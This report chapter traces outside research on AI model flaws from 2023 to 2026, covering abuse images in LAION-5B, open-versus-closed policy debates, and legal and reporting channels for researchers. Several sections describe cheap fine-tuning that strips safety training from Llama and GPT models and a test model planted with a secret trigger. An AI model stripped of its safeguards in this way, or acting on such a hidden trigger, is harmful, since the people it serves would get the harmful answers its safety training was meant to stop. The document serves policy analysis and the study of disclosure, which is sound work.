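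It is hard to say which effect is larger. Researchers have a reason to report what they find, and their reports can lead to fixes that protect every customer of a closed service. But nobody can count the attacks developed on open models and never disclosed, since attackers have no reason to report them. If one developer stopped publishing weights, attackers could practise on another developer's models, so the marginal risk of each release depends partly on which similar models are already available.

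Findings about one model also don't always apply to others. The prompt that made ChatGPT release memorised text caused all twelve open models in the 2025 study to drift off task, but they almost never produced training data as a result. The largest version of LLaMA, a Meta model, did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team spent $113 and recovered passages from 23 documents. A researcher who had worked only on open models would probably have missed this flaw in ChatGPT, which was one of its most serious.

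### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Outside researchers could also check training data that was public. LAION, a non-profit organisation, had published LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion online images and their captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION said it used rigorous filters to remove illegal content. In September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in a public dataset tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse.

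Thiel's report, published on 20 December 2023, identified 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The Observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to report the original image links to law enforcement, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. The suspected images made up about one in every 1.8 million entries, but any image of child sexual abuse records a crime against a child, and listing it in the index could lead developers to copy it.

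The finding also challenged a common explanation among anti-abuse researchers, who had thought that image generators could produce abuse imagery by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* (Stanford Internet Observatory) stated that developers had also trained models directly on abuse material. This doesn't show how much those images contributed to the models' ability to produce more. Hendrix (2023), introducing an interview with Thiel in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, wrote only that they may have contributed. Measuring the effect would have required comparing models trained with and without them.

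LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset the day before the report came out, saying it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. Stability AI, which had funded development of Stable Diffusion 1.5, told reporters that it used filters to keep unsafe content from reaching its models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI and copyright (2023). In 2024 LAION published a version of LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*.

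The cleaned dataset could help developers train new models, but it did not change models already trained on the old one. The best-known of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, built by the AI company Runway. In August 2024, eight months after the report, the model disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A note on a later re-upload, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, attributes the removal to Runway. It is uncertain whether the Stanford finding prompted the removal. IEEE Spectrum (2024) raised a possible link with abuse imagery only as a question in its headline, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*

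By then the weights had been public for almost two years. Runway could close its own page but not recall existing copies, and several users uploaded theirs again. Hugging Face displayed a count of 3.77 million beside one community copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The count probably shows recent downloads. Automated systems can download a model many times, so these are not counts of people, but the model clearly remained in wide use.

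Openness helped outsiders find this problem but also made it very hard to undo. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. OpenAI and Google keep the training data of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't search it and have to rely on the companies' own checks. But if either company found abuse material in its data, it could retire the affected model for all its customers.

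### Repairs without measurements

OpenAI, Google and LAION all made specific changes after outsiders reported these flaws, and OpenAI took only five days to act on Dropbox's report. None of them appears to have published a measurement of how well its changes worked. OpenAI could have rerun Nasr's test on the same model with and without the filter for about $200 in queries. The public evidence about that filter comes from a journalist and a customer, who both found cases it did not cover. For image generators, there is no figure showing whether people made less abuse imagery after LAION cleaned its data and Runway took down its page. Millions of downloads of the old model were still being recorded a year later, so there is little reason to assume that they did.

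## 2023 to 2024: how governments and scholars weighed open against closed models

In October and November 2023, four groups of researchers reported that a little fine-tuning could remove a chatbot's safeguards. Two groups altered open-weight models, and the other two altered OpenAI's closed models through a paid service that lets customers adapt them to their own work. Both supporters and opponents of restricting open models later cited these studies.

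### Removing safeguards from open and closed models

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its largest version was the most capable open-weight model available, and Meta had put a lot of work into training the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training on a single graphics processor for less than $200, as they describe in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. The altered model also scored slightly higher on two tests of general ability, so removing the safeguards had not made it less capable.

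These figures somewhat overstate what fine-tuning added. On another set of requests, a simple jailbreak had already cut the refusal rate of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%. The researchers counted refusals but did not test whether the answers would have helped anyone commit a crime. Two of the three worked at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI, and the Center for AI Safety supplied computing power. The researchers kept the altered weights private.

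In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in eight smaller open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and an hour of processor time. The examples were in English, but the altered models also gave harmful answers in French and Chinese. Two of the researchers worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had made one of the eight models.

Fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training even when its weights were secret. In 2023 OpenAI began fine-tuning private copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that customers uploaded. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the service with 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost under 20 cents, raised the share of answers with the worst score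 from 1.8% to 88.8%. The team came from three universities and IBM Research, and OpenAI had given them credits for its service.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) also used fine-tuning to remove the protections from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They worked with OpenAI and received part of their funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research. They tested only 59 requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 4 of them, some of which only arguably broke OpenAI's rules, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The altered model gave harmful answers to 56.

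| Study | Model | Weights | Cost | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | open | under $200 | refusals | 95% | 0.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | open | not given | harmful answers | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | under $0.20 | harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
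| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | closed | under $245 (estimate) | harmful answers | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, so the table doesn't show which model was easiest to alter.

Customers can also weaken safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For the small version of Llama 2-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

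Both teams that altered OpenAI's models reported their findings to the company. When Zhan and colleagues later reran their method, OpenAI had started to filter some harmful material, but their own training examples still got through. In December, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that the filter on GPT-4's fine-tuning service blocked openly harmful examples but let through harmless ones, which raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. It is rare for a report to be followed by both a change and an outside retest, though here the change covered only part of the problem. More than a year later, *Illusory Safety* (2025) described no progress on fine-tuning safety, and Microsoft (2026) also wrote that fine-tuning readily undoes a model's safety training.

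A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can defend its model by adding examples of refusals to whatever a customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues tried this against their strongest attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The company can also test each altered model before the customer uses it, but a careful attacker might pass that test. Qi's team made one model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% of requests that contained a secret cue.

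People who download an open model can leave such defences out, and altering the model soon became very cheap. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 cost under $2.50. Whoever did it could then share a small file that would instantly remove the safeguards from anyone else's copy.

### Two readings of the same results

Lermen's group saw their result as a reason for developers to stop releasing the weights of powerful models. They warned that a developer cannot recall a model that later proves dangerous. In a blog post about the experiment, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they encouraged Meta to reconsider its release policy. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposed limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models, so that malicious people could not remove their safeguards.

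Qi and colleagues argued instead that fine-tuning services brought the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. American senators were then proposing to license advanced models after testing them, and the team pointed out that a customer could change a model after it had passed. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, drew on this argument in January 2024 when it advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the models are open or closed.

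In *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* (Interconnects, October 2023), Nathan Lambert thought the new papers had undercut most arguments for requiring "safety" in open-weight releases. If refusal training did so little, its absence was a poor reason to block a release. He still wanted developers to publish weights.

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (December 2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar explained why the results did not surprise them. Training a chatbot to refuse works well at keeping ordinary users from running into offensive text by accident. It also slows down a teenager who wants to harass a classmate, because most people use finished products and won't install and modify a model. But a government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safeguards from an open one, or perhaps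 a closed one. Existing open models were good enough for scams and disinformation, so a ban on new ones would come too late. The three concluded that society should defend attackers' targets, such as social media platforms and vulnerable software.

Their argument is strong for crimes that an old model can help someone commit, but weaker for harms that would require a more capable future model, whose weights no one has yet released. They were also discussing chatbots that produce text, and accepted that the stakes would rise as people gave AI systems more autonomy.

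Longpre and colleagues wrote that outside findings had informed the debate over open and closed models, citing two essays, one by Lambert and one by Narayanan's group. Both essays rest on such findings, but they are arguments by researchers and do not record any government's decision. Five of the 23 people who signed Longpre's paper had also worked on the fine-tuning studies, so they were partly describing the influence of their own work.

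Both readings fit the data. Training a model to refuse is a weak safeguard against anyone who can fine-tune it, whether its weights are public or private. But OpenAI could also filter uploads, test altered copies and close accounts, while Meta could do none of this for a model on someone else's computer. Toh and Jain (2026) make this point in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but they also call the removal of safeguards "far cheaper" when weights are public. The 2023 figures don't support that claim, since the cheapest attack, at under 20 cents, was on a closed model.

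### The case for restricting the most capable models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the case for restricting release. Many of the group worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to Toh and Jain's summary, Seger's group recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. They thought developers could achieve many of the aims of open release by releasing a model in stages or giving approved people access to it instead.

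The argument against publishing a model's weights is that developers cannot recall them if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value, because people go on to use thousands of modified versions that nobody has tested. These problems may hardly matter for a weak model. Lermen and colleagues accepted that models of their time posed limited risks, and worried mainly about later ones that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

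Critics replied that the danger remained speculative. By early 2024 two studies, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, had compared people using language models with people using only the internet. Neither found that the models gave a significant advantage in finding the information needed for a biological attack. OpenAI was studying its own technology, and both studies tested models that are now old. They still showed that a model's ability to describe a pathogen is weak evidence of danger if a search engine can find the same facts.

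### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the benefits and risks of open release. Some of the 25 contributors worked for Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have an interest in openness. Others were academics at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere.

One benefit of open models is that many more people can examine them. Researchers had used open weights to study how models work internally and how to mark machine-written text. But Kapoor's group acknowledged that publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Researchers who want to know where a model's biases come from also need the training data.

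Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, and some research, such as simulating online behavior that includes abuse, needs a model without safeguards. Seger's group proposes to meet these needs by giving approved researchers special access. That could work for a well-connected university, but the developer would decide who may study its product, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

The last major argument is that closed models concentrate power, because each developer alone decides what its model will and won't say. This matters more as people come to rely on a few models for information. If thousands of products depend on the same model, they may all fail in the same way. People who adapt open models can set different rules and build more varied products.

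Openness does less to reduce concentration among the companies that train models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million in rented computing, which few universities could pay. They also did not expect open models to weaken the dominance of the leading chip makers. They noted that the economic benefits of openness were largely undocumented, so each side was asking policymakers to act on effects that nobody had measured well.

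### Marginal risk, step by step

The question of marginal risk, how much danger a release adds to what already exists, was an attempt to make the dispute easier to settle with evidence. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that a Stanford policy brief had already urged people to think in these terms. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps:

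1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, who would commit it, how, and with what resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Find out what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what open models add, compared with older tools and with closed models as they really are, including the ways around their safeguards.
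5. **Consider new defences.** Ask how easily people could adapt, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Set out what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

Kapoor's group worked through two cases. In the first, hackers or governments use a model to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools for this, some of them free. Defenders had the same tools, along with bug bounties and systems built in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. The group knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way.

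A closed model would have offered little more protection, because an attacker's request to find flaws in a piece of code looks much like one from the code's author. Both ChatGPT and Llama 2 spotted a recently reported flaw when the group showed them the code containing it. Defenders could also use models to check their own software, to which they usually have better access than attackers do. The group therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

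That judgment applied to the models of early 2024. The group assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically favour attackers. The judgment also covered only the discovery of flaws, and the group treated writing malicious software as a separate threat that needed its own analysis.

Their second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. The people who make these images often know the victim, though public figures are targets too. This abuse also existed before open models. People had used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram, running older software, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

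Here, however, open models had clearly made things worse. Someone could fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person and share the modified model, which others could then use without any skill. Companies with closed image generators could block such requests, but users of open ones easily got around the safeguards. Documented victims included teenage girls in a Spanish town.

New defences also looked difficult. Some of the models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically take them out of circulation. Websites can remove the images and the specially adapted models, and the charity StopNCII coordinates such removals, but people can still share them through private or encrypted channels. The group judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

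### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the six, on targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The other two, on voice-cloning scams and intimate images, gave some evidence of it.

The studies often failed to compare open models with the alternatives. The study of biological weapons did not compare the model with what anyone could find online, or examine how well the safeguards of closed models worked. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which probably matters more. Seger's paper, the one assessed for cyberattacks, gave no evidence that open models had contributed to a real incident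 and did not compare them with a closed model that someone had jailbroken or fine-tuned.

Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material addressed every step. David Thiel, who later found abuse images in LAION-5B, wrote it with two others. As a baseline, they found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They also showed that most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public.

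Kapoor's group stressed that an incomplete study might still be right. This matters if regulators restrict a release only after someone has proved its marginal risk, because missing research then counts in favour of release, even though it is equally consistent with danger. The group also acknowledged that its framework could not cover risks nobody had thought of, or weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

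Using the previous model as the baseline can also hide a gradual increase in harm. Suppose each new open model makes some crime 10% more common. Each release would look minor, but after ten the crime would be about 2.6 times as common (1.1^10). The framework allows other baselines, so an analyst could avoid this by comparing the crime rate after each release with the rate on a fixed date.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It added that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will lead to, because people keep modifying it.

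### From the White House to the NTIA report

American politicians were worried about open weights before the fine-tuning studies appeared. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a Meta model meant for approved researchers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then wrote to Meta's chief executive about the danger of misuse.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. It gave the removal of safeguards as an example of a security risk. The fine-tuning papers probably had little effect on the order's wording, since it cited no studies and the first of the papers had come out only that month.

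The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its report in July. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and act as they became more capable.

Independent research influenced the NTIA mainly by supplying a method and a finding that the evidence was thin. The agency cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and, like them, compared open-weight models with closed ones and with existing technology. Fine-tuning studies had established that people could remove safeguards, but the NTIA did not treat this alone as sufficient reason for a restriction. It also relied on considerations that no test of a model could settle, such as competition between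 companies and America's position abroad. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature came closer to regulating open models. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut the models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with mass casualties.

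Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Another amendment transferred responsibility for a modified model to whoever spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it.

The fine-tuning studies suggest that this second change would have done little for open developers. Someone could remove Llama 3's safeguards for less than $2.50, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every copy without them. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to make its safeguards last should hesitate to release a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Before the dispute over the bill developed, Kapoor's group had warned in general terms that open developers might be unable to meet duties covering how others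 later use their models. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing law would hold anyone liable when one party builds a safeguard and another removes it.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He called for rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems, but he did not base his decision on whether open models were more dangerous than closed ones.

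### The EU's lighter duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Neither requirement applies if a developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A model with public weights but a restrictive licence may not qualify for the exemption.

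The Act justifies the exemption mainly by the value of open models for research and innovation, and by the transparency that publication already provides. To address misuse, it withdraws the exemption from open models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers then have the same duties as developers of closed models, including assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. As Longpre and colleagues noted, they must also describe to the authorities any adversarial testing done by their own staff or by outsiders.

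By December 2026 both the exemption and its limit were in force. The duties applied to new models from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it fits the evidence from 2023 and 2024 poorly. Meta used 3.3 million processor-hours to train the Llama 2 models. The processors could perform at most 312 trillion calculations a second, so training all the models together took no more than about 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Llama 2, the best-known open model in the fine-tuning studies, would therefore have fallen well below the EU's threshold. Image generators that run on a phone take far less computing power to train, yet they were behind the clearest marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues identified. To cover them, lawmakers need other rules, such as the penalties for making or sharing sexual images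 without consent that several legislatures were already considering in 2023.

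## 2024 to 2026: legal protection and reporting channels for outside researchers

During 2024 the NTIA and Governor Newsom both asked for better evidence about AI models, but most companies' terms of service banned much of the testing that could supply it. Longpre and colleagues found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney. The companies wrote the bans to deter criminals, but they also cover researchers, because a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to send the same requests as someone who wants hate speech. The terms let the company close either person's account or sue.

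Midjourney had already banned Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, after he reported that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees. In its terms, the company warned anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

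Longpre's group compared seven companies' policies in early 2024:

| Company | Paid for reports of security flaws | Legal protection for testers | Gave reasons for blocking a user | Let users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | security and some safety research | no | yes |
| Google | yes | none | in part | no |
| Anthropic | no | security research only | no | no |
| Inflection | no | none | in part | yes |
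| Meta | yes | security research only | no | no |
| Midjourney | no | none | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | allowed testing but made no legal promise | no | no |

"Security research" mostly meant looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, and did not include getting a model to produce hate speech or abusive images. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw legal protection from someone whose findings embarrassed them.

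Meta's policies mattered less in practice, because researchers who downloaded Llama 2 had no account to lose. Longpre's group thought this was one reason so much outside testing used Meta's models. Even so, the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

Two American laws added to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised, which might include a researcher who breaks its terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Longpre's group cited no case of a company suing an AI researcher under either law. Its closest example was OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, in which the company alleged that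 the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case.

### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024 the group proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor, and announced an open letter in support on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

Under the legal part, a company would treat good-faith testing that followed its published rules as authorised under the computer-access law, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work had been done in good faith.

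The technical part covered accounts, since protection from lawsuits does little for a researcher the company has locked out. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. It would also offer independent review of applications for access, hear appeals, and not limit research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests.

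In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the rules covered, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's private data would have to stop testing, report it immediately, and delete all copies.

To help companies tell researchers from attackers, the group suggested that researchers register their projects in advance, listing their institution, their account and the sensitive topics they planned to test. If a company's systems flagged an account, staff could compare its requests with the registration. For example, a registered study of racial bias could explain a burst of offensive prompts, but not a series of questions about nerve agents. Universities could also vouch for their researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

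This arrangement would suit academics better than people like Southen, because one of the suggested tests was whether the account belonged to a recognised research institution. The group also acknowledged that a company can give up its own right to sue but cannot stop a criminal prosecution, and that in some places generating certain images is a crime even for research. It said the risks of misuse needed more study.

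In late January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper but before its publication, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre's group considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to full legal protection, but found its scope unclear. They emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research and received no reply. The group itself claims that its draft prompted the change, though the timing and the new wording support this. The change made research on OpenAI's models less risky for the researchers, which could make the models safer only indirectly.

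### The copyright petition

Some researchers tried to remove the copyright risk for everyone. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the bug bounty company HackerOne, asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs.

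In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that section 1201 was already hindering such research or was likely to. Several of the academics had also co-written the safe harbor paper. Opponents of the exemption included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared it would extend to disc players with AI built in. They and a group representing creative industries also argued that researchers' real problem was the terms of service, which a copyright exemption could not change.

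Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, agreed with them about the terms of service. In the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the research. She reasoned that a researcher who logs in with a valid password has not bypassed a digital lock, even if the company's terms forbid the account. In her view, a safeguard is not a digital lock on the software either, because an almost unlimited variety of other prompts gets through it. She thought a jailbreak was just a cleverly written prompt, which the system appeared to process like any other.

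Perlmutter also found no example of section 1201 stopping a study. Southen had finished his project, and Midjourney had not threatened him under that law. Other teams had tested jailbreaks and fine-tuning on closed models without apparent trouble. She added that granting an exemption might do harm by implying that any research outside it was illegal.

Her evidence does not rule out that the law discouraged people, because abandoned studies leave little trace. But the evidence that it did was also thin, because Longpre's group had relied on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledged that these left out anyone the rules had already put off.

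The NTIA (2024) supported an exemption and disagreed with Perlmutter about some jailbreaks. It thought a prompt would count as bypassing a lock if it made a model reveal hidden instructions that the developer had trained it to keep secret. It also gave more weight than Perlmutter did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them.

The Librarian accepted Perlmutter's advice and rejected the petition. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October, described section 1201 as "ill-suited" to settling policy on new technologies and urged Congress to consider the matter. Researchers did gain an official opinion that common ways of testing chatbots probably do not violate section 1201. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quoted Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, welcoming this as protection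 for good-faith researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warned that the computer-access law still posed a risk, and that section 1201 probably still prohibited breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

The decision is also relevant to the debate over open and closed models. Perlmutter concluded that the obstacle for researchers was the companies' control of their closed services, and she noted that the petition's supporters had not identified any research on open models that had been hindered. Midjourney could still have closed Southen's accounts if copyright law had changed, but no company could have cut off his access to a model he had downloaded.

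### Standard reports and FLARE-AI

Researchers who found a flaw often had trouble reporting it. Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that neither emailing the developer nor shaming it on social media guaranteed a fix.

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed borrowing three practices from software security: standard reports, disclosure programmes at every developer, and legal protection for testers. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounties for other companies, so they could expect more business if developers adopted the proposals.

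A standard report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it broke. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel also recommended stating how often the bad output appears. This matters more for AI than for most software, because a chatbot may answer a question harmfully once and refuse it the next time. Stating the frequency would also let the developer compare failure rates before and after a repair, a comparison missing from most of the cases in 2023 and 2024.

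The group wanted disclosure programmes to cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and to let people report anonymously while still being able to answer the developer's questions. Many companies offered only an email address. The group's most ambitious proposal was a central body to pass reports between developers. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the researcher tells only one, the other three remain exposed, and publishing the jailbreak after the first company fixes its model could increase the risk to the others. The body would alert everyone affected and decide how long to wait before publication.

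Part of this plan became a working tool on 1 July 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The free website prepares one report for many recipients. They and their colleagues had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that each collected different information under different rules. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

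Someone using FLARE-AI first answers a few questions about the kind of problem. If it involves child sexual abuse material, the site refuses the material and directs the person to the authorities, because possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise the person fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and the site shows only the relevant ones. It then suggests suitable developers, incident databases and security bodies to receive the report, and the person chooses which to include. The finished report is a file that recipients can sort automatically.

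One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software flaws, arranged repairs with all the affected companies, and then published advisories, so no company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring the person who found it. CERT/CC already does for software much of what the 2025 proposal wanted a central body to do for AI.

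Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process. Zhu and her co-authors, whose tool it is, listed CERT as a recipient, but said that the demonstration version delivered reports only to a few unnamed organisations that had agreed to take them. Otherwise, people had to download the report and send it themselves. Even if the tool delivered every report, developers would not be obliged to reply or fix anything.

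### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

| Developer | Where an outsider could report a jailbreak, August 2026 |
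|---|---|
| OpenAI | a private bounty for biological risks; a public safety bounty that excluded most jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | a private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; an open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of one model |
| Google | feedback buttons and a legal complaint form |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | an email address |
| Meta | no dedicated channel; its disclosure programme excluded jailbreaks |

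These channels have expanded somewhat since 2024. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It excluded jailbreaks that only produced rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI also made its temporary biological bounty a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

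Researchers had to apply to join the private bounties and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred them from discussing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave thought it unclear whether someone who had signed could warn another company that the same jailbreak worked on its model. If such warnings are not allowed, the agreements prevent the sharing between developers that FLARE-AI was meant to make easier.

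The companies also decided how serious each report was, often by unpublished criteria. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave wrote that developers listened to his own organisation's reports, but even then disputed how severe the problems were and set their own timetable for fixing them. Anthropic made an exception to these practices after its model Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. It published a draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks and let people report them without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

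Legal protection also remained uncertain. HackerOne's records now have separate entries for a security safe harbor and an AI safe harbor. For an older Anthropic disclosure programme, since merged into the company's bug bounty, the security entry is "yes" and the AI entry is blank. A blank entry on a closed programme is weak evidence of Anthropic's current policy. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also thought existing protections might not cover jailbreaks, since companies often excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes.

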